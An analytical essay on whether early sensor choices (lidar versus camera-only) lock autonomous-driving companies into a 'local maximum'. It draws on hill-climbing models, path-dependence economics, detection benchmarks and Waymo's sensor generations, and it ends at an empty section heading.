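# Local maxima in autonomous-driving design: whether sensor choices lock companies in

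## What a local maximum is and when a company is locked into one

On 7 February 2018 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, "will drive companies to a local maximum". He added that those companies would find it very difficult to get out (*TSLA Q4 2017 Earnings Call*). In August 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis that carry lidar, said much the same about driving with cameras alone. Both companies claimed that an early choice of sensors can lock a rival into a design it will later regret.

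The term "local maximum" comes from mathematics and is usually explained through hill climbing. A walker in thick fog wants to reach the highest point in the region but can feel only the ground within one step. She takes any step that leads up and stops when none does. This always brings her to the top of a hill, but it may be a foothill, with the real summit across a valley. In engineering, each spot on the ground stands for a design, its height for how good the design is, and one step for a change to one part. A local maximum is a design that any change to one part makes worse, although a better design exists that differs in more than one part. The global maximum is the best of all possible designs.

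### The sensors and the task

A camera is a passive sensor. It records the light that reaches it, so it captures colour, lettering and lane paint, but it does badly in glare and darkness, and software has to work out distances from the images. Lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors are active. Each emits a signal and measures what bounces back, as Andrew Miller describes in *Seeing Like a Sedan*. Futurism's *Elon Musk Calls Out LIDAR Tech as "A Crutch" in Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) explains that lidar emits pulses of infrared laser light and times their return. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an echo that comes back after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, and the object is 30 metres away. Many such measurements make a three-dimensional picture of the street, but they don't capture the words on signs. Radar uses radio waves, which get through dust and fog far better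 than light does but give a coarser picture. Ultrasonic sensors use sound and work only at close range, for example in parking.

A vehicle's sensor suite is its full set of sensors, including their number and positions. Sensor fusion combines data from several kinds of sensor into one picture of the surroundings. Miller's example is Stanley, the Stanford University car that won a 2005 desert race organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. When dust blinded Stanley's camera and lidar, its radar could still detect metal obstacles. Camera-only driving uses neither lidar nor radar. When Musk spoke, Tesla's cars were not yet camera-only; they also carried a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors.

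The other important distinction is who is responsible for the driving. A driver-assistance system steers and brakes while a human supervises and stays responsible. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, or FSD, is driver assistance despite its name, and as Miller notes, Tesla added the word "Supervised" to it in 2024. In driverless operation, nobody in the car supervises. An attentive driver catches some of what the sensors miss, so a cheap sensor suite may well be the best choice for an assistance product that sells in the millions and still be inadequate for a driverless taxi. A company can therefore be at the global maximum for the product it sells today but only at a local maximum for the one it has promised.

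### An example with four designs

Suppose a carmaker can equip its cars with cameras alone or cameras plus lidar, and can run either camera software or fusion software, which is written to combine camera and lidar data. That makes four designs. The scores below are invented, and each one covers everything the company cares about, such as safety, cost and sales.

| | Camera software | Fusion software |
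|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 70 | 50 |
| Cameras and lidar | 60 | 90 |

The company starts with a score of 70. Its engineers add a lidar without changing the software, and the score drops to 60 because the company is paying for a sensor whose data the software cannot use. They then remove the lidar and try the fusion software with cameras only, and the score is 50 because that software relies on the lidar's distance measurements. The score reaches 90 only if the company makes both changes together. A company that tests one change at a time and keeps whatever helps will stay at 70 indefinitely, even if it runs every test correctly.

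Adding lidar alone lowers the company's score of 70 by 10 points, and adding fusion software alone lowers it by 20. If the two changes didn't interact, making both would lower the score to 40. The actual score is 90, 50 points higher, because lidar is useful only with software that uses it and fusion software is useful only with lidar. For 70 to be a local maximum when making both changes would give a higher score, the interaction must add more points than the separate changes take away (here 50 against 30). If the parts did not interact at all, any pair of changes that raised the score would include at least one that raised it alone, so a hill climber could never get stuck.

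If the 70 and the 90 are exchanged, the company that uses lidar and fusion software sits at 70, and the best design is cameras with camera software, at 90. If the lidar company removes its lidar but keeps its software, it falls to 50. If it installs camera software but keeps the lidar, it falls to 60. The lidar company is now stuck at a local maximum, which is the situation Musk described. The concept fits either table, so calling a rival's design a local maximum is not an argument without evidence about the scores.

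### Why parts that depend on each other create many peaks

Two decisions give only four designs, which anyone can check. Real systems involve many more decisions, and the number of local maxima grows quickly with them. The management scholar Daniel Levinthal applied this point to companies in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997). He borrowed a model from evolutionary biology, where Kauffman and Levin's *A General Theory of Adaptive Walks* (1987) had examined how organisms evolve when the effects of their genes depend on one another.

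The model describes an organisation as a list of N attributes, each with two possible settings. Each attribute contributes to the organisation's fitness, its overall chance of doing well, by an amount that depends on its own setting and those of K other attributes. A computer draws a random contribution for each combination of these settings, and the organisation's fitness is the average of its attributes' contributions. When K is zero, each attribute has one best setting regardless of the others, so the landscape has a single peak, and any firm that improves one attribute at a time will reach it. As K rises, a change that helps in one context can hurt in another, and the landscape develops many peaks.

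When every attribute depends on every other, neighbouring designs have unrelated scores. A design with N attributes has N neighbours and is a local maximum if it scores higher than all of them. Because the N + 1 scores are effectively random draws, the chance of this is 1/(N + 1). There are 2^N designs, so there should be about 2^N/(N + 1) local maxima. That gives 93 among 1,024 designs with ten attributes, and roughly 50,000 among a million with twenty.

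On such a landscape, where a firm ends up depends on where it began. *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* found that an organisation's form at founding has a lasting effect on its later form, because the starting point influences which peak it reaches through local improvement. Marengo, Settepanella and Valente (2023) likewise state that local adaptation takes agents to the closest peak, which may be far from the best one. So two companies with equally good engineers, one starting from cameras and the other from lidar, could both improve every year without ever converging on the same design.

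In Levinthal's model, a firm can leave a peak only by a long jump, in which it changes many attributes at once and keeps the new form if it performs better. A random jump is unlikely to improve a firm that is already doing well. On a fully random landscape, the next try beats the best of n earlier random tries with probability 1/(n + 1), so improvements take longer to find as the design gets better. Long jumps matter most when the environment changes and old peaks become lower. After such changes in the model, tightly coupled organisations (those whose attributes interact strongly) failed at high rates, and their survival was strongly associated with successful "reorientations". Loosely coupled organisations showed no such association because they could adapt piece by piece.

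The simulation applies only partly to carmakers. An automated car seems tightly coupled, since engineers train and test its software on data from a particular sensor suite. But the simulated firms can't test a new design before adopting it, and they have to accept the result. A carmaker can fit lidar to twenty test cars and develop fusion software on them for two years while it goes on selling the old design. In the example, such a company gets to measure the 90 before it gives up the 70. It can also treat new sensors and new software as one project, in which case the double change is a single step and 70 was never a local maximum. Whether a design locks a company in therefore depends partly on how much the company can change and test at one time.

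Musk's phrase may also remind some readers of how engineers train neural networks, the software that interprets the sensor data, but getting stuck there is a different problem. Training adjusts a network's numerical settings to reduce its error, so the feared trap is a local minimum rather than a maximum. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) argued that poor local minima are not the main obstacle in large networks. A point is a minimum only if the error rises in every direction, and with thousands of directions or more, some almost always lead down. Training is slowed instead by saddle points, where the error rises in some directions and falls in others, and the flat ground around them makes them look like minima. In tests on small image-recognition networks, points with high error did tend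 to have more directions leading down, as the paper predicted. *FOCUS* (2025) recounts that researchers once valued random noise in training partly because it helps a network escape local minima, while recent work on large language models treats noise as a hindrance. These findings can't settle whether a company is stuck with its sensors, because it faces a handful of yes-or-no decisions, each expensive to reverse, with no gradual path between having a lidar and not having one.

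### Path dependence, and how much of it is a mistake

If a company can see a better design but does not move to it, the cost of moving must explain why. Economists call the way earlier choices change the cost or value of later ones path dependence. The classic case is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) calls a sequence of economic changes path-dependent when events far in the past, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the outcome. By David's account, the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged his typewriter's keys by trial and error around 1870 so that the typebars would jam less often. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 machines with the resulting QWERTY layout. Rival machines came on the market with mechanisms that avoided this jamming, and some had a more sensible keyboard. Yet by the mid-1890s the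 industry was settling on QWERTY.

David explained this with three conditions. The parts of the system had to match, since a typist trained on one layout was of little use on another. The layout became cheaper to use as more people adopted it. And the investment was close to irreversible, because typists could not easily unlearn a layout. He called the machines the "hardware" and the typists' memory the "software", and noted that keyboards were getting cheaper to change while the growing number of typists was getting more expensive to retrain, so manufacturers fitted the machines to the typists. The distinction is useful for cars, where the price of a sensor is the most visible cost of a change but not necessarily the largest.

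W. Brian Arthur supplied the general theory. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars arrive and nobody cares which side of the road to drive on. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone chooses it. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed that an economy can settle in this way on a technology that may not be the efficient one. In his model, two types of buyer arrive in random order, one preferring technology A and the other B, and each sale of a technology makes it more attractive to later buyers. If a buyer who prefers B gets 10 from it and 8 from A, plus 0.1 for each earlier sale of the one she picks, she will buy A once it leads by more than 20 sales. So will everyone after her, and the lead can only grow. The tutorial *Arthur's model of competing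 technologies with increasing returns* shows that, in general, A becomes locked in when its lead exceeds (b − a)/s, where b and a are the B-preferring buyer's natural payoffs from B and A, and s is the value each earlier sale adds. With an endless supply of buyers, one technology or the other is certain to become locked in.

David and Arthur were both explaining markets, in which thousands of separate buyers would have to switch together. A railway that changes its track gauge also depends on others, because it loses its through traffic unless neighbouring lines change too, as the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* points out. A carmaker is in an easier position because its cars can carry lidar whether or not other companies' cars do. Increasing returns can still apply within a single company, however. Sydow et al. (2009) apply path dependence to single organisations and argue that self-reinforcing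 mechanisms can lead one into lock-in by stages. In automated driving, the obvious candidate for such a mechanism is data. Each mile a fleet drives with one sensor suite adds to the data engineers use to train software for that suite, which makes the present design a little better and a different one relatively less attractive.

Does any of this amount to an error? The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis thought that the literature had been careless on exactly this point. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), separated three claims:

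- First-degree path dependence: an early choice is costly to leave, but nothing has gone wrong. A carmaker picked cameras years ago, and with everything it knows today it would pick them again.
- Second-degree path dependence: the choice turns out to be inferior, but nobody could have known it at the time. The carmaker passed over lidar because of its price, and the price then fell further than anyone had reason to expect.
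- Third-degree path dependence: the outcome is inferior and the error is, or was, "remediable". Someone knew of a better option that was feasible and worth its cost, and the company still did not take it.

They argued that only the last of these is a real failure, and that it should be rare. If people know about a better option that is worth more than it costs to reach, somebody stands to profit by reaching it. In Arthur's kind of market, the owner of the better technology could subsidise the first buyers and recover the money from later ones. If nobody knows about the better option, people may later regret their choice, but no one has made an avoidable mistake.

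Their test case was the video recorder, where an early lead did not lock anyone in, though on a simple reading of Arthur it should have. Sony put its Betamax on sale in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. But the rival VHS format had a larger cassette and recorded for longer, which mattered to buyers. By mid-1979 VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one in the United States, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had switched to it.

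QWERTY has held up badly as an example. David's case that it was a costly error relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which retraining typists on a rival keyboard reportedly paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis disputed that history, and Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, later concluded that the layout was a highly efficient adaptation to the problems of its day. David argued in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* that his critics had misjudged what his theory implies for policy. The evidence favors the critics on the question of proven, avoidable errors. But the mechanism David described is still sound, and it can hold a company in place even if nobody made a mistake.

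From here on, lock-in means staying with a design because leaving it costs too much, even though the company would not choose it if starting afresh. A locked-in company can be behaving sensibly. It is making a mistake only if it stays when switching would pay, and it knows or could readily find out that this is so. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument suggests that such mistakes should be even rarer inside one firm than across a market, since a firm that owns its hardware, software and data has nobody to coordinate with. For cars, the argument's weak point is that a firm may be unable to tell whether switching would pay. Engineers at rival companies have disagreed for years about which sensor suite is better, and while that question is open, a company may keep the worse suite without being at fault.

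### When a change pays

Changing a design is worthwhile when the gain exceeds the switching cost. Both are spread over several years, so a company has to discount later amounts. The notebook entry *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* does this by comparing the present value of the gain with the cost of the switch. The hard part is listing all the costs. For a change of sensors, they include the hardware, the new software, the lost use of old data, what the company owes existing owners, and worse performance in the meantime.

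A hypothetical example shows how the items can together determine whether a company is locked in. A carmaker sells a million cars a year and is considering adding lidar. Buyers would pay $800 more for the improved car, and the extra hardware costs $500 per car. The company looks five years ahead and discounts at 10 per cent a year.

| Item | Present value, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Extra revenue from new cars | +3.0 |
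| Extra hardware in new cars | −1.9 |
| New software | −0.4 |
| Lost use of old data | −0.2 |
| Worse performance in the meantime | −0.3 |
| Result for new cars alone | +0.2 |
| Debts to 500,000 existing owners, at $1,000 each | −0.5 |
| Result with existing owners included | −0.3 |

Adding lidar would be worthwhile if the company had only new cars to consider, but not if it also has to pay the people who bought the old design. Lidar is as good as before, but the company is locked in by a promise it made to earlier customers. If buyers valued lidar twice as much, the company would no longer be locked in.

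How much use a company loses from its old data depends on what it changes. If it adds a lidar and keeps the same cameras, the old recordings may still help to train the new software, in which case the loss is small. The loss is larger if the cameras move or the new software depends on lidar measurements that the old recordings lack. When a trained model loses accuracy because its input differs from its training data, for instance because the input comes from a different sensor, engineers call this a domain gap, and they can measure its size.

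Worse performance during a switch is easy to overlook because the company isn't billed for it. *Disruption costs, learning by doing, and the choice of technology* (Pérez and Ponce, 2013) models two firms that compete on price, one of which can adopt a new technology. The adopting firm starts at a disadvantage because the change disrupts its business, and it gets better at the technology only by making sales. If its rival captures those sales, the disadvantage can last. In the model, firms sometimes reject a technology that would have left everyone better off. A carmaker faces a similar problem if its new software drives worse than the old for a year, and worse driving can also hurt people.

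Sunk costs do not belong in the table. If a company has spent $2 billion on camera software, that money is gone whether or not it adds lidar, so it is no reason to stay with cameras alone. Whatever the old software can still do at no further expense does count. Liebowitz and Margolis give the general rule that a firm with fixed assets will keep an inferior technology as long as the running cost of the old one is below the full cost of the new. Suppose the old system costs $700 a car to keep producing, plus $200 a car for development that is already paid for, while a new system would cost $800 a car in total. A newcomer would choose the new system, because the old one would cost it $900 a car. The established firm is right to keep the old system, because continuing costs it only $700 a car.

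Debts to owners can mislead in a similar way, because they are a switching cost only to the extent that switching creates or enlarges them. A carmaker that has sold a feature its old hardware cannot deliver may owe those buyers a remedy whichever sensors it puts in next year's cars. That debt may be very large and still give the company no reason to keep the old design. But if adopting a new sensor suite would amount to admitting that the old one could not do the job, and would bring claims that might otherwise never have come, those claims are a switching cost.

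For the same reason, new cars need to be considered separately from cars already on the road. A change to new cars can arrive with a new model, when the factory is altering the wiring and bodywork anyway, and the cost per car is mostly the price of the parts. A retrofit, which means fitting new hardware to an existing car, is done one car at a time in a workshop, and the body may have no opening for the sensor and no cable leading to it. If the company doesn't retrofit, it either maintains separate software for the old sensor suite as long as those cars are in use, or stops improving them and settles with any owners who paid for more capability. A robotaxi operator that owns its whole fleet has no such owners to settle with and can run the old cars until they wear out.

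## Musk's 2018 argument that lidar traps the companies that use it

Musk made his claim in reply to a question about redundancy. On the call, an analyst from Goldman Sachs asked why Tesla expected cameras and radar to be enough for a driverless car when most competitors said they also needed lidar. He also asked what Tesla would do if regulators required it. Musk did not answer the part about regulators. The rest of his reply, in the transcript of Tesla's call, comes down to this:

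1. People built the road system for eyes ("passive optical", in his words).
2. A car that is to drive anywhere, even as its surroundings change, must therefore recognise images extremely well.
3. Once it can, lidar adds nothing. It can't even read signs.
4. Lidar is a "crutch". It brings early progress without good vision, and so draws effort away from vision.
5. Companies that lean on it end up at a local maximum, while those that take "the hard path" of image recognition reach the global one.

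The claim that lidar leads companies to neglect vision is an interpretation of the word "crutch", which Musk did not explain in 2018, but his argument fails without it. If lidar only wasted money, companies could remove it once their cameras were good enough and be better off immediately, so they would not be at a local maximum. They are trapped only if they have neglected vision so badly that removing lidar would make their cars much worse.

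Musk said that perhaps he was wrong, in which case he would "look like a fool," but added that he was quite certain he was not.

Musk was harsher at Tesla's Autonomy Day, an investor event on 22 April 2019. "Lidar is a fool's errand and anyone relying on lidar is doomed," he said, according to Miller. The Christian Science Monitor's *Musk plans to roll out fully self-driving Tesla next year* reports that this put Tesla at odds with nearly all of the more than 60 American companies then working on driverless cars.

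Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI team, supplied a missing step in Musk's argument. In the transcript *Tesla Autonomy Day 2019*, he calls lidar a "shortcut" that avoids visual recognition, which he sees as the real problem a driverless car has to solve. He says lidar makes for fast demonstrations and gives a false sense of progress. In his view, the hard part of driving is handling the many rare events, such as overturned cars or trucks carrying other trucks, and only a very good visual system trained on a great many examples will cope with them.

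### How much a driverless car needs its cameras

Hardly anyone disputes that a driverless car needs good cameras. Todd Neff, who has written a history of lidar, replied to Musk in LIDAR Magazine's *Elon Musk is Right—Lidar is a Crutch*, and he too relied on cameras to tell a red light from a green one and an ambulance from a delivery van. The dispute is over whether vision has to work "extremely well". Cameras can be used both to recognise objects and to locate them. A car with lidar still needs cameras for recognition, but lidar measures distances directly, so the vision software can be weaker at estimating them without making the car worse.

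Karpathy argued that lidar helps little with recognition. He said a few laser points aren't enough to distinguish a plastic bag from a tyre. Neff disagreed, claiming that lidar can be used to distinguish a trash bag in the wind from a boy on a tricycle. Some recent scenes shown in *FOMO-3D* (2026) support Karpathy. In them, a detector using lidar alone misses traffic cones, construction workers and another adult, and labels an emergency vehicle as an ordinary car. A model using camera images finds the people and identifies the emergency vehicle. These scenes are hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens. They are also evidence against driving with lidar alone, which none of Tesla's rivals proposed.

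Karpathy's other argument was that his audience had driven to the event without "shooting lasers out of" their eyes. This shows that eyes and a human brain are enough to drive as well as a human, but it does not show that a particular set of cameras and a particular computer are. Miller points out that human eyes have a separate system of cells for low light, which cameras lack.

### Whether lidar adds anything to good cameras

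Musk wanted to combine cameras with "increasingly sophisticated radar" for snow, rain, dust and fog. He therefore accepted that even with good vision, a second kind of sensor helps where light fails, and he objected only to choosing lidar for that role. He said it was silly to emit light at 400 to 700 nanometres when cameras collect those wavelengths anyway. But that range is visible light, and lidar uses infrared. In any case, lidar adds the timing of the echo, which an ordinary camera does not record at any wavelength.

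A second sensor helps more when it doesn't fail at the same moments as the first. Suppose cameras miss one dangerous obstacle in 100,000, lidar misses one in 1,000, and the car brakes if either detects something. If the failures are unrelated, both sensors miss one obstacle in 100 million. If a tenth of the camera's misses happen in fog that also blinds the lidar, both miss about one in a million, which is still ten times better than cameras alone. Because the improvement is proportional, lidar still helps as cameras get better, though there are fewer accidents left to prevent. Braking when either sensor detects something also causes more false alarms.

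Zhao, Zheng and Li (2026), in *SARFusion*, explain that snow, rain and fog can degrade both camera images and lidar measurements, whereas strong sunlight mainly harms the images. Lidar is therefore a poor backup for cameras in fog but a much better one in glare. Zhao, Zheng and Li also warn that a detector that tightly blends data from the two sensors can let bad data from one corrupt good data from the other.

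#### The Pseudo-LiDAR experiment

Ten months after Musk's call, a Cornell University group published evidence that seemed to support him. Camera-based detectors had been far worse than lidar detectors at locating objects in three dimensions, and researchers had generally blamed inaccurate distance estimates. The group argued in *Pseudo-LiDAR from Visual Depth Estimation* (Wang, Chao et al., 2018) that most of the difference came from how the software represented those distances.

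The Cornell group used a stereo pair, two cameras side by side. An object's position shifts slightly between the two images, and its distance is the focal length in pixels times the gap between the cameras, divided by the shift in pixels. Earlier methods attached these distances to the flat image, where faraway cars are tiny and neighbouring pixels may belong to objects many metres apart. The group instead turned every pixel into a point in space, as if a lidar had measured it, and trained existing lidar detectors on these points.

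They tested the method on KITTI, a standard set of street scenes, and scored it by average precision, which rises as a detector finds more of the real objects and raises fewer false alarms (100 is perfect). For cars of moderate difficulty, with a strict requirement for overlap between the predicted and true boxes, the best earlier stereo method scored 9.8. Pseudo-LiDAR scored 37.9, and the same detector with real lidar scored 73.5. When the group gave that detector the Pseudo-LiDAR distances in the old flat form, it scored only 6.6. So a good part of lidar's apparent advantage had come from a weakness in camera software, as Musk would have expected.

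But slightly more than half of the gap remained. Cameras came close to lidar on nearby, unobstructed cars with a looser overlap requirement, scoring 87.2 against 90.5. On pedestrians, they scored 19.4 against 56.5. Much of the problem is geometry. With two cameras half a metre apart and a focal length of 700 pixels, a car 10 metres away shifts by 35 pixels between the images, and a one-pixel error misplaces it by about 30 centimetres. At 50 metres the shift is 7 pixels, and measuring it as 6 puts the car at 58 metres. The error grows roughly with the square of the distance. Higher resolution would help, as the group's images had only 0.4 megapixels. The follow-up paper, *Pseudo-LiDAR++* (2019), still found a "notable performance gap", and one of its remedies was to correct the camera distances with a few measurements from a cheap, very sparse lidar.

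#### The gap in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now mostly compare detectors on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 twenty-second scenes from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, a lidar and five radars. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) describes the scoring. A detection counts if its centre lies within a set distance of the centre of a real object of the same class. The mAP is the average precision over four such distances (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres) and ten classes. A second score, the NDS, is based half on mAP and half on how accurately the detector estimates properties such as position, size, direction and speed.

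*RoPETR* (Ji, Ni and colleagues, 2025) reported what was then the best camera-only NDS on the test scenes, using sharper images and test-time augmentation, which means running the detector on several altered copies of each image and merging the answers. *MambaFusion* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) combined cameras and lidar without test-time augmentation, and *SARFusion* is a more recent fused system. The best recent camera-only result on the validation scenes comes from *Foundation4D* (2026), by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Its score somewhat overstates how well the detector would work in a moving car, because it also uses images from moments after the one it is judging, which the car would not have yet.

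| Detector | Sensors | Scenes | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPETR | Cameras | Test | 61.9 | 69.0 |
| RoPETR, sharper images and augmentation | Cameras | Test | 64.8 | 70.9 |
| SARFusion | Cameras and lidar | Test | 72.5 | 74.4 |
| MambaFusion | Cameras and lidar | Test | 73.2 | 75.9 |
| Foundation4D | Cameras | Validation | 60.9 | 66.5 |
| SARFusion | Cameras and lidar | Validation | 71.1 | 73.7 |
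| MambaFusion | Cameras and lidar | Validation | 72.7 | 75.0 |

Lidar therefore still adds about 8 to 12 points of mAP. In 2021 the difference was around 25 points, with the camera-only detector DETR3D at 41.2 and the fused detector PointAugmenting at 66.8. Camera-only detectors have closed much of that gap, but even with augmentation, the 2025 camera-only result is below what fused systems scored in 2021.

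Camera detectors also improve when given the geometry they lack. *Leveraging Previous-Traversal Point Cloud Map Priors for Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (2026) gave a detector a stored three-dimensional map of the street from an earlier drive, and the detector placed objects more accurately. On this evidence, published camera detectors are not yet good enough to make lidar redundant. The benchmarks can't refute Musk, because his claim was about what happens once cameras are good enough. Tesla's own software may be better than the published detectors, since it learns from far more data.

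### Why an average score says little about rare failures

None of this directly shows how safe a car would be. The nuScenes test set has 150 scenes, or 50 minutes of driving, while a driverless car has to go millions of miles between serious crashes. Even if a detector made no dangerous mistakes in those 50 minutes, we could only be 95 per cent confident that it makes them less than about once every 17 minutes on average.

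The average also doesn't show how the mistakes are distributed. Suppose two detectors each miss 5 per cent of all pedestrian sightings. One occasionally loses each pedestrian for half a second, which barely affects how the car drives. The other detects 19 pedestrians perfectly but never detects the twentieth. They could get much the same score, though only the second is likely to kill somebody. Miller describes two fatal crashes in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, in which Teslas on Autopilot, the company's basic driver-assistance system, drove into the sides of white trailers crossing the road. The federal investigators found that the vision systems had failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. A second sensor is meant to catch failures like that, even though they barely change an average.

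The benchmark also ignores vehicles more than 50 metres away, a distance a car at 108 kilometres an hour covers in 1.7 seconds. On NVIDIA's own recordings, *Foundation4D* scored 52 mAP for the main classes within 64 metres but only 11 between 108 and 200 metres. Lidar data also gets sparse at long range, so these figures don't show how much lidar would help there.

The benchmark may also make cameras look worse than they are. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) rescored older detectors with a measure that emphasises safety-critical errors. A one-metre error matters a great deal if it places a cyclist outside the car's path when she is in it, but much less if it misplaces a van parked well off the road. The usual error measures had penalised the camera-based detectors more heavily, and some detectors' apparent gains over others shrank under the new measure.

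### Whether lidar draws effort away from vision

The first half of this claim, that lidar brings early progress, has good support. Neff credits lidar with the improvement between the 2004 desert race, which no vehicle finished, and the 2007 contest in a mock city, which most of the finalists completed. He skips the 2005 race, in which five vehicles finished the desert course and the winner had five laser scanners on its roof. But Neff sees this progress as a reason to use lidar, arguing that contact lenses are crutches too.

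Benchmarks also suggest how lidar could weaken the incentive to work on vision. *MambaFusion* reports that disabling five of its detector's six cameras lowered mAP only from 72.7 to 67.9. This is roughly the redundancy the Goldman Sachs analyst was asking about, but it also means that a team trying to raise this score has little to gain from better cameras. Such a team would spend its time on the lidar, whereas a camera-only team can improve only by improving its vision.

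A good test of whether this happens inside companies would be to switch off the lidar on a long-time lidar user's cars and compare their driving with that of a camera-only company's cars on the same roads. Records of how each company divided its engineers and computing between sensors would also help. Companies don't publish such test results or records, so the evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from universities, which have different incentives.

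The available evidence mostly goes against Musk's argument. Companies that use lidar cannot neglect cameras altogether, because their cars need them to read traffic lights. Research on systems that combine the two sensors also includes a good deal of work on vision. *SARFusion*, for example, has a branch that detects objects from camera images alone, which the system can fall back on when the lidar data are bad. More importantly, lidar measurements are useful for training camera software. When the Cornell group trained its distance software on 3,712 images labelled with lidar measurements, instead of 200 images from a standard stereo set, the score for cars rose from 27.4 to 37.9. NVIDIA likewise made the distance labels for its new benchmark from lidar recordings. Wang and colleagues proposed that expensive cars with lidar could continuously train the camera software for cheaper cars without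 it.

Tesla did something similar with radar. Karpathy said at Autonomy Day that his team used the forward radar to label the distances of objects in camera images, so that the network could learn to judge distance from the images alone. If an active sensor can train a camera system at Tesla without becoming a crutch, lidar can presumably do the same at other companies, depending on how they use it.

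Waymo poses a problem for Musk's argument as a whole. Miller reports that by late 2025 its lidar-equipped cars were carrying passengers without drivers in parts of five American cities. Either Waymo had made its vision good enough for those streets despite the lidar, or a car can drive there without the kind of vision Musk thought essential. Musk's defence would rest on the phrase "any given environment", because Waymo's service is confined to certain areas of certain cities. A service that limited could be a local maximum, and the way to test this is to see whether it keeps spreading.

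### Price is a separate complaint

In the same answer, Musk said that lidar makes a car "expensive, ugly and unnecessary" and would leave the companies that use it at a competitive disadvantage. In 2019, by Miller's figures, a Waymo may have carried more than $100,000 of sensors and computers, while Tesla's approach added perhaps $2,000 to a car. The cost was a serious objection to lidar in privately owned cars, though Neff thought it mattered less for robotaxis that work at all hours. But lidar's expense doesn't trap a company, because the company can stop buying it and the price can fall, as it later did.

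Price does affect the trap indirectly, through data. Kilian Weinberger, one of the Pseudo-LiDAR researchers, explained in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* that cameras are cheap enough to put in every car Tesla sells, so all its customers collect data for it. Miller puts the 2019 totals at over a billion miles for Tesla and about 10 million for Waymo. This difference could give a camera company the kind of lasting, self-reinforcing lead that economists describe. But the lead would come from the size of the fleet, and a carmaker that can afford lidar in every car it sells gets as many miles from a fleet of the same size, with distance measurements included.

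### What the claim predicts

If Musk was right, companies that rely on lidar should progress quickly and then stall, while companies that began with cameras overtake them and drive in more places at least as safely. A company that tries to give up lidar should find its vision software weak and need years to rebuild it.

*Tesla touts lidar-free autonomy* (2019) reports that Musk also predicted at Autonomy Day that carmakers which had invested in lidar would eventually drop it. This prediction fits badly with his argument that lidar is a trap that is very difficult to get out of. If a company drops lidar easily, that is evidence that lidar is unnecessary, at least for its product, but also that lidar had not trapped the company.

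| What a company does | "Lidar is unnecessary" | "Lidar traps its users" |
|---|---|---|
| Removes lidar and soon drives as well as before | Supports | Counts against |
| Removes lidar and drives worse for years, while camera-only rivals pull ahead | Supports | Supports |
| Keeps lidar and keeps extending its driverless service | Little bearing | Counts against |
| Adds lidar to a mature camera system and drives better | Counts against | Little bearing |

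In each case it matters whether the product is driver assistance or driverless. Musk gave no date by which lidar users would be stuck, so his supporters can always say that a company that is still improving has not yet reached its peak. More useful questions are whether the company's progress has slowed while that of camera-only companies has not, and what it would cost the company to remove the lidar.

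## Waymo: changing the sensors of a robotaxi fleet

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent, Alphabet, should be the clearest test of whether lidar traps the companies that rely on it. So far it has neither stalled nor found its sensors very hard to change, contrary to what Musk's account implies. Mathews (2025), in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*, counted five cities with Waymo service in mid-2025. Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) counted 11 or more in May 2026, and Axios' *Waymo's cheaper robotaxis collide with China crackdown* (2026) reports that Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened to the public on 1 September. Waymo introduced a new sensor suite during the same months.

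The new suite still includes lidar, though. The change shows how easily Waymo can rearrange its sensors, but it is weaker evidence of how hard it would be to give up one type.

### The fifth and sixth generations

Waymo calls its combined sensors, computers and software the Waymo Driver, and numbers the versions by hardware generation. Waymo (2020) introduced the fifth generation in March 2020 on the Jaguar I-PACE, an electric SUV. One lidar covers all directions to more than 300 metres, and four short-range lidars around the sides cover the area close to the car. The radar, a new design, is better than ordinary car radar at picking out stopped or barely moving objects.

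Waymo (2024) presented the sixth generation in August 2024. It debuted on the Ojai, an electric van from Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely.

| | Fifth generation | Sixth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | March 2020 | August 2024 |
| First vehicle | Jaguar I-PACE | Ojai |
| Cameras | 29 | 13 |
| Lidars | 5 | 4 |
| Radars | No number in the announcement | 6 |

The sensor counts are consistent across sources. Waymo lists 29 cameras on its I-PACEs, and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Unveils Its 5th Generation Autonomous Driving Technology* (2020) gives 29 cameras and five lidars. Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver* reports the same reductions.

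Waymo could remove 16 cameras because the new ones are much sharper. Waymo says the sixth generation's main camera sensor has 17 megapixels, while other carmakers might use 5 or 8. At the same level of detail, one 17-megapixel image covers about as much of the scene as two 8-megapixel images or three 5-megapixel ones. Waymo says the camera costs the same as a traditional automotive camera. Its custom chips also do processing that would otherwise need several separate components.

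The number of lidars changed less, but Waymo redesigned how they light up a scene and process the returns, so they detect objects better through road spray and produce less distortion near highly reflective signs. The short-range lidars also supply exact distances to objects in the camera images, distances that Musk thought cars should learn to estimate from cameras alone.

On this evidence, Waymo doesn't appear to have neglected its vision work because it has lidar. But Musk was talking about vision software, and good camera hardware doesn't prove that the software is good.

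### What the sensors cost

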